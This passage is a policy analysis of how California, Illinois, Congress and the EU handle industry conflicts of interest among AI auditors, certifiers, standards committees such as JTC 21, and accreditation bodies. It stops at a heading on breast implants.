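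The accountant's seat attracted less attention than the two business seats but raised a similar problem. The commission would decide when auditors should lose their registration and which ones deserved the higher status of independent verification organisation. An accountant whose firm audits AI systems has a more direct interest in those decisions than an AI developer does. Counting the two business seats, up to three of the seven members could have had a commercial stake in the commission's work.

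### The law that California passed

The Chamber still thought seven people were too few to cover every use of AI, and the committee's analyst had suggested relying more on an existing state agency or on working groups. On 24 August the legislature went further and removed the commission and both tiers of standards. The software industry group BSA welcomed both deletions. An agency with working groups replaced the commission, which was in line with the Chamber's objection and the analyst's suggestion, but no single reason for the change is on record. The Senate accepted the final text by 37 votes to none, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

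The law requires the Government Operations Agency to write the criteria for designating verification organisations. Industry has no vote, but the agency must set up working groups to gather views on standards and criteria, and these must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The agency then reports the groups' findings to the legislature.

Specifying rivals is sensible, since a rival's engineer may well notice when a company calls an inconvenient rule impossible. But the law does not make members declare their interests, and it sets no ratio between engineers and safety experts, so an agency that invited ten engineers and two safety experts would comply. The engineers' influence will depend on how much the agency's own staff know, because an official who can't judge a technical claim may adopt it.

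The rule about money changed in the last days. The 24 August text defined a verification organisation as one without "any financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The final text keeps the ban on operational and management dependence but drops the word "financial". It allows a verification organisation to charge the company reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.

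A strict ban on financial dependence might have left few private certifiers in business. There are only a few frontier developers, so a firm that specialises in assessing them will depend on a few large customers. The compromise, a ban on fees tied to results, is understandable, but it blocks only the crudest kind of influence. It would have done very little in Gujarat, where a plant could drop a strict auditor.

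The independence requirement also narrowed. In 2025 it meant independence from the AI industry, but the final law requires independence from "the party being assessed". A verification organisation owned by Google could meet that requirement when it assessed OpenAI. The agency would have to catch this conflict under the general duty to manage conflicts of interest, whereas the EU's rules for notified bodies explicitly name competitors.

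Earlier versions had also let the state withdraw a certifier's status if a model it had certified later caused serious harm. That gave certifiers a reason to be strict even if they had ties to industry. Under the final text, such harm can lead to withdrawal only if it raises doubts about the certifier's competence or integrity, or reveals another listed fault, such as lost records.

Hiring a verification organisation is voluntary. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is much weaker protection than the near-immunity of April 2025, so developers now have less reason to corrupt a certifier, but also less reason to accept a strict one.

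Neither law stops industry from assessing itself, although Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said when Newsom signed the bills that the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 more modestly, as a voluntary and flexible framework.

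### Who may work as an AI auditor

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, creates the state's register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct. A year earlier, the bill had stricter rules on former employees.

*AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, an August 2025 analysis, describes a bill that would bar auditors from having any financial interest in a company they audit, apart from their fee. Auditors also could not take a job at the company for 12 months after the audit, or audit a company that had employed them in any role in the previous 12 months.

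In the signed version on CalMatters, the 12-month wait applies only to people who worked on the subject of the audit. Under the old text, an engineer who had run a developer's chatbot filter would have had to wait a year before auditing anything at that company. Under the signed version, she could audit its recruitment software without waiting.

This narrower rule makes sense in a field with a few hundred specialists. It will be harder to apply to a frontier developer's whole safety programme, because most of the developer's safety staff will have played some material part in it.

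The rule on later jobs is much weaker, because the ban on job talks ends with the audit and an auditor can apply to the company the next day. A company also doesn't need to discuss a job during an audit if everybody in the field knows that it hires auditors. The legislature ended up with a waiting period before an audit and none after it, whereas the January 2026 version of SB 813 made commissioners wait a year before joining a certifier.

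AB 1405 also bars an auditor from assessing a system or process that it materially designed, built or ran for the audited company. This ban has no time limit, but it applies to the registered auditor, which will usually be a firm. It is unclear whether the ban would stop the engineer from assessing her own filter two years later as an employee of an audit firm that had no part in building it. The general ban on relationships that would impair objectivity probably should stop her.

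The law requires a firm to make sure that its audit team collectively has the necessary knowledge and skills, including specialised expertise. Because the requirement applies to the whole team, a firm can put one former developer alongside several people who have never worked in the industry, much as the nuclear industry mixes permanent inspectors with visiting peers. The audit report must also describe any material gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor. That could help readers more than a declaration of interests, because they would learn which questions the auditor could not answer.

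The law instead treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and competence rules if they comply with their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This is reasonable for independence, since accountants have had detailed rules on it for decades. It is less convincing for competence, because the profession's code requires competence in general, but an accounting licence is no evidence that someone can tell whether a chatbot's safeguards work.

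Few companies may be required to hire auditors under these rules for a while. According to the Assembly committee, no bill requiring independent AI audits had become law in California as of July 2026, despite several attempts. An earlier version of SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier models, required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the final version did not. Two bills that would require annual audits of companion chatbots were still before the legislature.

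The committee's analyst thought that audit requirements had failed because nobody had settled who could be an auditor or what standards auditors should follow. On that view, California was right to start with the auditors. But a company that doesn't have to buy an audit can also drop a strict auditor and go without one, and independence rules can't prevent that.

### The governor's order

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which speeds up both laws. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the agency must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. The deadline for the registry of auditors also moves up to 2027, though the summary gives both May and December as the month.

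The order also called for recommendations from the agency and national experts by 16 November 2026. They had to consider whether verification organisations should work on site at frontier developers, and whether they should check the developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. They also had to consider a "kill switch" that the government would verify and wider reporting of incidents in which people lose control of a model.

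On-site work would give assessors much of the practical knowledge that the trade groups said outsiders lacked. It would also expose them to the developer's culture every day, which SB 813's criteria barely cover. The shorter deadline could also give industry more influence, because a rushed agency will welcome a finished draft and large companies have the staff to write one.

### Illinois, Congress and other states

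In the spring of 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which would make audits compulsory for developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By July the governor had signalled that he would sign it. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, which compares the bill with SB 53, a third party would audit each developer annually and have access to all the material reasonably necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

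SB 315 relies on disclosure to deal with conflicts of interest. The audit report must name the people who worked on the audit, list any conflicts they have and explain how the auditor manages conflicts. The Attorney General and the state's emergency agency can read the full report, while the public gets a summary. If the summary leaves out a conflict, a regulator who reads the full report can still allow for it, but the public may never learn of it.

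The bill requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. That is a demanding requirement in finance, but Brundage and colleagues found that frontier AI doesn't yet have generally accepted criteria detailed enough to use, so the auditor will choose many of them. Illinois has the stronger obligation, while California has more detailed rules about who may do the work.

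The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the verifiers, write the conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice, and suspend or revoke licences. The draft leaves hard questions about industry ties, such as waiting periods for former employees, to the centre. The FRONTIER Act would also rely on licensed verifiers. Neither proposal had become law by December 2026.

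If a legislature leaves such details to an agency, the agency can tighten a waiting period as the pool of auditors grows. But the debate then moves from a public vote to a technical consultation, where companies with a direct interest are likely to be better represented than anyone else.

All of these measures leave payment with the developer. Anthropic, one of the developers, proposed going further in June 2026. Its policy framework, which the Assembly committee's analysis quotes, suggested government money or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. A company that supports such a plan in principle may still oppose a bill to enact it, but its support makes it harder to argue that the industry could not accept one.

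Other states are trying smaller versions. In a letter opposing SB 813, TechNet mentioned a proposal for verification organisations in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and complained that developers would face conflicting definitions of best practice. If the states' conflict-of-interest rules also differ, an engineer could be independent enough to audit a model in one state but not in another.

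### Europe's panel of independent experts

The EU's AI Act excludes industry from the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Article 68, which sets up the panel, requires its members to have expertise in AI, be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and publish a declaration of interests. The panel can alert the office to a model that may pose a risk across the Union, and it helps develop methods for evaluating models.

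How many experts this rules out depends on the meaning of "provider". The Act's definition covers anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even for free. A university that releases a model for public use may be a provider, and on a strict reading its professors could not serve. A looser reading would exclude only professors with a personal stake in the model. The strict reading would exclude some of the academics who know most about building large models, and it would add little independence, since a professor is unlikely to make much money from a free model. Grants are a harder case, because a researcher whose laboratory relies on a company's money may depend on that company more than a former employee does.

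Excluding industry is less of a drawback here than it would be for a certifier. The panel gives advice and issues warnings, while the AI Office makes the decisions. The office can also demand documents from developers directly, so it can get their knowledge without giving them seats on the panel.

### The rules side by side

The four versions of SB 813 appear separately here, because each gave industry a different role.

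| Rule | Seats | Staff | Money | Required competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, April 2025 | No seats reserved or barred; certifiers audit their own boards | Attorney General weighs independence from the AI industry, with no threshold | Certifiers audit their own funding | Attorney General weighs staff qualifications |
| SB 813, January 2026 | Commissioners may not work for AI developers or deployers | Certifiers' independence weighed, with no threshold; commissioners wait a year before joining a certifier | Commissioners may hold AI shares only through funds; certifiers audit their own funding | Commissioners need skills in AI technology or policy |
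| SB 813, June 2026 | Two of seven for AI businesses | Conflicts that impair independence count against an auditor | No separate rule on fees | Verification organisations must be able to assess safety and foreseeable risks |
| SB 813 as signed | No commission; engineers from rival AI companies join advisory groups | No operational or management dependence on the assessed company | Market-rate fees allowed, but not fees tied to results | Sufficient technical expertise |
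| AB 1405 as signed | No board | 12-month wait for people who worked on the subject of the audit; no job talks during it | No interest likely to impair objectivity; reasonable fees allowed | The team must collectively have the necessary skills |
| Illinois SB 315 | No board | Audit report lists staff and their conflicts | Audit report explains how the auditor manages conflicts | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |
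| EU scientific panel | Closed to people who are not independent of AI providers | Members must act impartially | Public declaration of interests | Scientific or technical expertise in AI |

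## Standards bodies: balancing interests instead of excluding them

The EU keeps AI providers off its scientific panel, but it has left the details of its safety requirements for high-risk AI to a committee that includes dozens of people from technology companies. Standards bodies nearly always let industry take part and rely on seat limits, public comment and voting rules to stop it from taking over.

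Standards bodies include industry partly because most standards are voluntary, and companies ignore standards they can't follow. Another reason is fairness. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American standards, and its *Essential Requirements* (2025) give anyone with a direct and material interest in the result the right to participate. The same interest would be a reason to exclude someone from a certification body.

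### From proposal to appeal

Suppose an American standards body wants to write a standard for how a hospital chatbot hands a patient in crisis over to a nurse. Under ANSI's rules, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The body announces the project. Anyone can comment for 30 days, and if someone objects that the project duplicates or conflicts with an existing American standard, the two sides must meet to discuss it.
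2. A committee, which ANSI calls a consensus body, agrees on a draft. An interested outsider can ask for each member's name, affiliation and interest category.
3. The body publishes the draft for comment. It must try to resolve every objection, and it must tell each objector what it did and why. If it then changes the draft in substance, it has to publish the change for comment too.
4. The committee votes. Members first see any objections that remain unresolved, and they may change their votes in response.
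5. Anyone whom a procedural failing has harmed can appeal, first to the body and then to ANSI. The body has to hear appeals about procedure only, so a nurse who thinks the handover rule is dangerous may not get a second hearing on that point.

The ANSI definition of consensus, which LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process* quotes for an American laser-safety committee, requires an effort to resolve objections and more than a simple majority, but not unanimity. In ANSI's example of a sufficient vote, more than half of the committee returns a ballot, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of those who vote yes or no vote yes.

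### The one-third rule on a committee of 30

ANSI sorts members into interest categories, and every body must at least consider producers, users and general interest. No category should hold more than a third of the seats for a safety standard, or a majority for any other standard.

On a safety committee of 30, producers may therefore hold ten seats. The table applies ANSI's example voting rule to four possible votes.

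| Situation | For | Against | Abstain | No ballot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the producers are in favour | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | Fails |
| Only the producers are against | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Passes, with exactly two-thirds |
| Only the producers are against, but one other member abstains | 19 | 10 | 1 | 0 | Fails, with 65.5% |
| Producers are in favour and nearly half the committee doesn't vote | 10 | 5 | 1 | 14 | Passes, with exactly two-thirds |

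When everyone votes, the producers can't pass a draft alone, and they are one vote short of being able to block one. If a single member outside their group abstains, they can block it. They can also win a vote when turnout is low, although ANSI makes this less likely by requiring committees to let members who miss a meeting vote before or after it.

If the committee decides that its standard is not about safety, producers may hold 15 seats, and 11 votes are enough to block it. The committee could plausibly decide either way about a standard on how chatbot companies keep their records.

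The cap is also weaker than it first appears. ANSI describes the one-third figure as the "historical" criterion and can approve a different formula. A committee that exceeds the cap must look for members from other groups, but the rules don't say it must stop work until it finds them. Nobody has to check whether one interest dominates unless an interested party complains in writing.

Companies could still control a committee that meets the balance rule. A bank that builds a product on a developer's model counts as a user, so a committee could have ten AI developers, ten companies that depend on them, and ten professors and patients' representatives. Each category would hold exactly a third of the seats, and the 20 companies could pass anything they agreed on. ANSI forbids bodies to invent categories to avoid the balance rule, but this committee wouldn't be doing that, because "user" is one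 of ANSI's three standard categories.

### The committee writing Europe's AI standards

In June 2021 two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. Two years later the European Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Once the Commission approves a standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, any company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity" with the matching part of the AI Act. Most providers of high-risk systems will then assess themselves, so the wording of the standard will settle many of the questions that a certifier would otherwise decide.

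JTC 21 has no equivalent of the American cap. Companies, universities and charities join a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, which nominates experts to the committee's five working groups. The experts write the drafts, and the national delegations vote on them. EU law also gives small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups a right to take part through four organisations that the EU helps to fund, which cannot vote.

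The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), for which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) provides the secretariat, reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting. They included consumer and trade union representatives, children's rights campaigners and a small-business association.

Outsiders can't easily find out who the rest are, because the committee does not publish a list of members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to work it out. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added others whom colleagues' posts or conference profiles linked to the committee. They found 143 people:

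- 54 worked for corporations, including four current Microsoft employees and four from IBM
- 24 worked for consultancies
- 23 came from universities and think tanks
- 13 came from civil society
- the remaining 29 belonged to none of these groups.

Corporations and consultancies made up 55% of the sample. The observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. The Commission told it that more than 200 experts were involved, so the sample covers about 70% at most. The observatory sees no reason to suspect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but this seems doubtful, since a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more reason to advertise a seat than a civil servant does.

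The European Commission first responded in January 2025, accepting that industry was still the majority and calling this a functional feature of highly technical standards. A year later, it gave a different account in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a survey, begun in March 2025 by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

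Both figures could be true of the same committee. If the survey counted self-employed consultants as independents, much of the gap would disappear. In the observatory's own sample, 62% of people were not corporate employees. ANSI avoids this problem by classing consultants with the organisation that pays for their participation. The survey results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how the survey classed consultants.

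### The reply to the critics

The observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, asking that the Commission apply something like the rules for its own expert groups, which cover balance, conflicts of interest and published membership. The Commission answered that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that applying such a rule to JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of "much needed technical industry expertise". It also argued that it is reasonable for companies to help write the standards because they are the main users.

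CEN and CENELEC added that they had done more than usual to keep the public informed about the AI standards, through a website, a newsletter with about 500 subscribers and a public enquiry on each finished draft.

This is a good answer to the demand for a conflict-of-interest ban, but a weak one to the demand for a list of members, because publishing affiliations would not exclude anybody. ANSI already requires its bodies to give members' affiliations to interested parties on request, whereas under the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct, participants are not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Even the Commission, which has seven officials registered as observers on the committee, says it can see only which national body appointed each expert.

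In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman said the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

### Who does the writing

Even a committee with balanced seats could produce a lopsided text, because taking part requires money and time. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and national bodies charge membership fees. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told the observatory that consolidating her side's comments while also attending meetings was a full-time job. An expert from a non-profit said it took nine months to get access to the documents.

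According to the Commission, the EU's grants for standards work average about €1.37 million a year to the consumers' organisation and €366,000 to the trade unions. The Commission's evaluation found that such funding mostly covers these groups' costs, but it has to support their work on all European standards, of which AI is a small part.

Few members write the drafts. An officer on one national AI committee told the observatory that about 20 people followed the work and at most five did the drafting. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, explained why this favours large companies. A draft often starts as an empty page and a call for contributions. A company with an internal policy can offer it as the first text, and everyone else then has to argue for changes.

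A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has an office. One expert recalled people from seven countries raising their hands to make similar points, which looked like consensus until it turned out they all had "the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, though a delegation's head has to present the position its members have agreed on.

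Consultants make industry influence harder to see, because members in JTC 21 meetings hear a speaker's name and country but not who is paying her. Some of the observatory's sources suspected that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. Most of these accounts come from people on one side of the argument, several of them anonymous, so they are better evidence of how influence could work than of how often it occurs.

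The clearest case is a dispute in which the companies did not get their way. ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. A Microsoft employee who had edited it also became the European committee's editor for the same subject. According to one expert who sat on both committees, American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act.

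The Commission objected to the standard's definition of risk, which it read as risk to the organisation rather than to people's health, safety and rights. Under that definition, a hospital software company could weigh a danger to patients against its own commercial opportunities. The members eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted European law and departing from the rest. The Commission also ruled that 42001 was unsuitable for this purpose.

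Civil society's experts on the committee told the observatory that they were making a difference, and this case gives their claim some support. But the company side was also arguing for a text that the Commission would probably have refused to approve. A private standards body without government review might have adopted 42001 and avoided the argument, which delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

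### Years late

The standards were due in 2025, but none was ready by then. At the November 2025 meeting, Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. This counts against the view that industry seats supply knowledge, because the shortage arose on a committee where, by the observatory's count, more than half the members worked for companies or consultancies. James Davenport, who convenes one of its working groups, appealed for contributors in the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. Their outline of the bias standard marks the part on measuring bias "help welcomed". The engineers with the most expertise may be choosing better-paid work over drafting meetings.

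Disagreement slowed the work too. In December 2025, the group drafting the risk management standard was still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider its decisions on earlier comments. The cybersecurity group was rewriting its draft after the Commission found it inadequate.

Companies arguably gained from the delay in the standards. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education were due to apply from August 2026, but a law passed in July postponed them to December 2027 to allow time for the standards, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices now apply from August 2028. Some of the observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately slowing the European work so that international standards would fill the gap. They offered no direct proof, but a body that lets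 companies write standards should probably not let them benefit when those standards are late.

The first of the standards, EN 18286, is now in use. It covers quality management, the subject of the dispute over 42001, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. It has counted as a route to compliance since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox notes in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that the presumption of conformity covers only Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. Companies still need standards on other subjects, such as risk management and accuracy.

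### What the companies contribute

The best argument for accepting these drawbacks is that someone has to turn the law into requirements a company can be tested against. The AI Act requires, for example, that training data be sufficiently representative. For software that sorts emergency patients, a usable standard would need to name the groups to compare, the statistic to calculate and the smallest sample that gives a meaningful answer. Someone who has built such software would know that hospitals often record ethnicity badly, and that a test which assumes complete records would fail everyone or be quietly ignored.

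Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, as these approved texts are called, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices and other people should be able to reproduce the tests. When the Commission reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, one of its main criticisms was the level of detail in their technical requirements. People with practical knowledge are the obvious people to supply that detail, but companies also have a motive to keep it out. JTC 21's then chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the observatory that many stakeholders preferred standards about best practice to enforceable requirements.

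Practical knowledge does not settle how much bias is too much. An engineer can say that software misses 4% of serious cases in one group and 6% in another, and what it would cost to close the gap, but whether the gap is acceptable is a question about patients' rights. *Standardised bias*, an article on the European standards bodies, reports some commentators' view that a standards body must either answer such questions itself, without the legitimacy to do so, or seek consensus among people with different interests, which may be impossible. The committee could reasonably give companies a large say in how to measure the gap and a small one in setting the limit, but its procedures don't separate the two decisions.

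Participation is also supposed to increase adoption, since companies are more likely to follow a standard that their own engineers helped to write and know to be workable. This matters a great deal for voluntary American standards but less in Europe, where the law rewards companies for following a harmonised standard whoever wrote it. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls these standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act. A start-up with no seat on the committee has much the same legal reason to use them as Microsoft does.

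### From writing a standard to granting a certificate

Standards committees have admitted industry for over a century, which is a fair argument for allowing it on AI certification bodies. But a standards committee can tolerate members with a stake in the outcome partly because other people can catch its mistakes before anyone relies on the result. Under both the American and the European procedures, outsiders can read the draft and object to a clause, and the committee must deal with their comments before it votes. In Europe, the Commission then checks the final text, and national governments or the European Parliament can still challenge it after publication. The flaw in ISO/IEC 42001 was visible to anyone who compared its definition of risk with the law's.

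A certificate is a judgement about one company, and the evidence behind it is usually confidential. If a certifier accepts a weak explanation for a chatbot's failed tests, the hospital that buys the chatbot will see only the certificate, not a draft of the decision or the evidence. So a company's influence on the certifier is much harder to detect than its influence on a standard, and public comment can't correct for it.

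Balance would also work differently when a committee decides whether to certify a single chatbot, because one producer wants the certificate and the others are its competitors. A committee with a third of its seats for industry would satisfy ANSI's rule, but the applicant's rivals would have nearly enough votes to block its certificate.

Speed matters too, because a certifier may have to decide within weeks whether a certificate is still valid after a model update, while the average European standard takes about six years. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed cutting that to four, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026). The proposal, which the European Parliament and the member states still have to consider, would strengthen the duty to include academics and civil society. It would also let companies use some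 intermediate results to demonstrate compliance before a standard is finished. Part of the public checking that makes industry's role tolerable would then come after companies had begun to rely on those results.

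## Accreditation: checking whether certifiers are competent and impartial

Buyers rarely see the evidence behind a certificate, so they have to trust the certifier, and accreditation gives them some reason to. An accreditation body reads a sample of the certifier's files, watches its assessors at work and decides whether the certifier is competent and impartial enough to continue. The international standards for this work require both competence and impartiality, and they allow industry into some roles but not others. Official approval of certifiers has failed badly at least twice, in the cases of breast implants and of the cladding and insulation on Grenfell Tower in London.

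### From the government down to the company

Europe has the most developed version of the chain. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, describe how it works. All four work for Germany's national accreditation body, so they know the system well and have some stake in its reputation. From the top, the links are:

- **Government** sets up or recognises the accreditor. EU law allows each country only one, a non-profit body with public authority.
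- **The accreditor** checks the certifier against an international standard, and can suspend or withdraw accreditation.
- **The certifier** checks the company's product or its management, and issues or refuses the certificate.
- **The company** tests its own product first and keeps the records that everybody above it relies on.

Accreditors also inspect one another, with teams from other countries visiting every few years.

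Each body in the chain sees less of the product than the one below it. Suppose a certifier issues 500 certificates a year, 25 of which it should have refused, and the accreditor reads ten files chosen at random. There is about a 60% chance that the accreditor sees none of the 25. A sample this small may still be enough to catch bad methods, because they will show up in most files. But a certifier that has good written methods and bends them for a few important customers could pass inspection for years.

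### What the standards ask of a certifier

The accreditation standard depends on the type of work a body does. Jacobs and colleagues list ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, 17020 for inspection bodies, 17021-1 for bodies that certify management systems and 17065 for bodies that certify products. European accreditors prefer 17065 for the AI Act's certification procedure because the certifier has to examine the system's technical documentation as well as the provider's management.

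Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier can't design, make, install or sell the kind of product it certifies, or advise its clients on their products. Someone who has advised a company on a product can't review that product or decide whether to certify it until a set period has passed. The certifier or its scheme chooses the period, commonly two years. At least one person who took no part in the evaluation must make the final decision.

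The standard also requires a "mechanism for safeguarding impartiality", usually a committee. Its members must represent the parties with a significant interest, and no single interest may predominate. The certifier's own staff count as one interest. The standard lists the certifier's clients, manufacturers, trade associations, regulators and consumer groups among the possible members. A chatbot developer could therefore sit on the committee that safeguards its own certifier's impartiality.

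The committee doesn't rule on certificates, so this is less of a problem than it sounds. It advises on policy and looks for signs that commercial pressure is affecting the certifier's work. If management ignores its advice, the committee can go to the accreditor or the authorities. But the certifier decides whom to invite, which is a weakness. A developer, a trade association and a hospital software firm may count as three interests, yet all may prefer a lenient certifier and have little reason to report one.

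ISO/IEC 17020 goes further in admitting industry. Its 2012 edition recognises three types of inspection body:

- Type A is independent of everyone who designs, makes, sells, owns or uses the things it inspects.
- Type B is a separate part of a larger organisation and inspects only for that organisation. Its inspectors can't design or make what they inspect.
- Type C belongs to an organisation that does design or make such things, and may also inspect for outsiders. It has to keep the two kinds of work apart, and normally the same person can't make and inspect the same item.

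An AI developer's internal testing team could in principle qualify as type B if it had its own reporting line and did no development work. A hospital would know from the type B label that the team's report was a careful self-assessment, which it might otherwise mistake for an outside evaluation.

The same standard requires inspectors to understand the technology used to make a product, how people use it and what defects may appear in use. This is close to a definition of implementation knowledge. According to Jacobs and colleagues, European accreditors also require auditors who assess a manufacturer's whole quality system under certain product laws to meet several of 17020's clauses on competence, so that they can make professional judgements about the product itself.

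ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that the European Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, which already requires certifiers to consult a balanced group of interested parties about threats to their impartiality, and adds requirements on what auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take. The certificate covers how a company manages AI, so a developer could hold one while its chatbot gave dangerous answers, if it had sensible procedures for finding and fixing them.

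ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors, bars them from selling certification or consultancy and requires them to give interested parties a balanced say. They must also have assessors who understand the field, which will be difficult in AI because the accreditor's assessor has to know enough to tell whether the certifier's assessor was right.

### Europe's notified bodies

Notified bodies, the certifiers that Article 31 of the AI Act governs, also approve medical devices and other products that can't be sold in the EU without their approval. *Notification*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that they are called this because a national authority verifies and designates each certifier, then notifies the European Commission and the other member states. Accreditation is the preferred way for a certifier to prove its competence, but it is a separate step from notification.

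Article 31 is as demanding about knowledge as about independence. According to the AI Act Service Desk, a notified body must always have enough staff with experience of the relevant types of AI system and data. It may use outside specialists but needs enough expertise of its own to judge their work. It must also carry liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability.

These duties are compatible because the ban on involvement in high-risk AI is written in the present tense, so an engineer who left a developer last month does not break it. Article 31 sets no waiting period. The body's general duty to protect its impartiality should stop her from assessing her own work, but each body will write its own procedures for preventing this.

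Other EU laws are more relaxed about who owns the certifier. *Chapter VI Conformity Assessment Bodies*, which covers rail equipment, lets a body that belongs to a trade association qualify if it shows that it is independent and has no conflicts of interest. Article 31 has no such clause. An AI industry association that wanted to run a notified body would have to show that it was independent of the competitors of any provider it assessed, and those competitors would probably be its members.

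### When companies may assess themselves

Many high-risk systems will never meet a notified body. Jacobs and colleagues set out the rules:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Software for hiring, education, law enforcement and most other listed uses | The provider itself |
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, if the provider fully applies approved standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
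| Biometric systems without approved standards, or where the provider applies them only in part | A notified body, with some exceptions for police and immigration authorities |
| AI in products such as medical devices, machinery and toys | Whoever the existing law on that product requires |

Providers of biometric systems need an outside certifier until the standards being written by JTC 21, the committee with so many company members, are ready. After that, they can do without one. The committee's work will therefore determine how often anyone independent checks these systems.

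The last row has gaps too. An AI safety component in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires a third party to assess it. Jacobs and colleagues point out that custom-made medical devices are mostly exempt from third-party assessment, even in some riskier classes, so AI in them can escape the high-risk rules. Some product laws also let a notified body approve a product without auditing the maker's quality system, which the AI Act's own procedures treat as central. The European Union's amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), clarifies that putting high-risk AI in a product does not automatically mean that a notified body must assess it.

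Under one change, the Commission itself is to be responsible for assessing systems that its AI Office supervises, before they go on sale, where the Act requires an outside assessment. The office's remit covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so a frontier developer's product could be assessed by a public certifier that doesn't need the developer's fees. No accreditor will oversee the Commission, though.

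### How many bodies are ready

By late 2026, probably no notified bodies, or very few, had been designated under the AI Act itself. BSI, the British standards and certification company, launched an assessment for high-risk biometric systems in October, but Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes it as a pilot that only helps companies prepare until BSI is designated. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that the Dutch accreditor had made it the first accredited certification body for biometric AI under the Act, but the announcement doesn't mention notification.

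Governments are also behind. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which tracks the Act, counted nine member states that had named both the authorities that approve certifiers and those that police the market. Twelve had done part of this and six had done none.

Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, says designation can't begin until the EU and national governments adopt further rules, perhaps in early 2027. It expects bottlenecks before the rules for AI in medical devices take effect in August 2028. Its members want an easier path to designation, but the dates support its forecast. The July 2026 law lets bodies already approved under product laws assess AI in those products for 18 months, under certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules apply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the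 new deadlines are fixed, so a shortage of certifiers won't extend them.

A long queue is bad for independence, because governments short of certifiers will hesitate to remove a poor one.

### The breast implants

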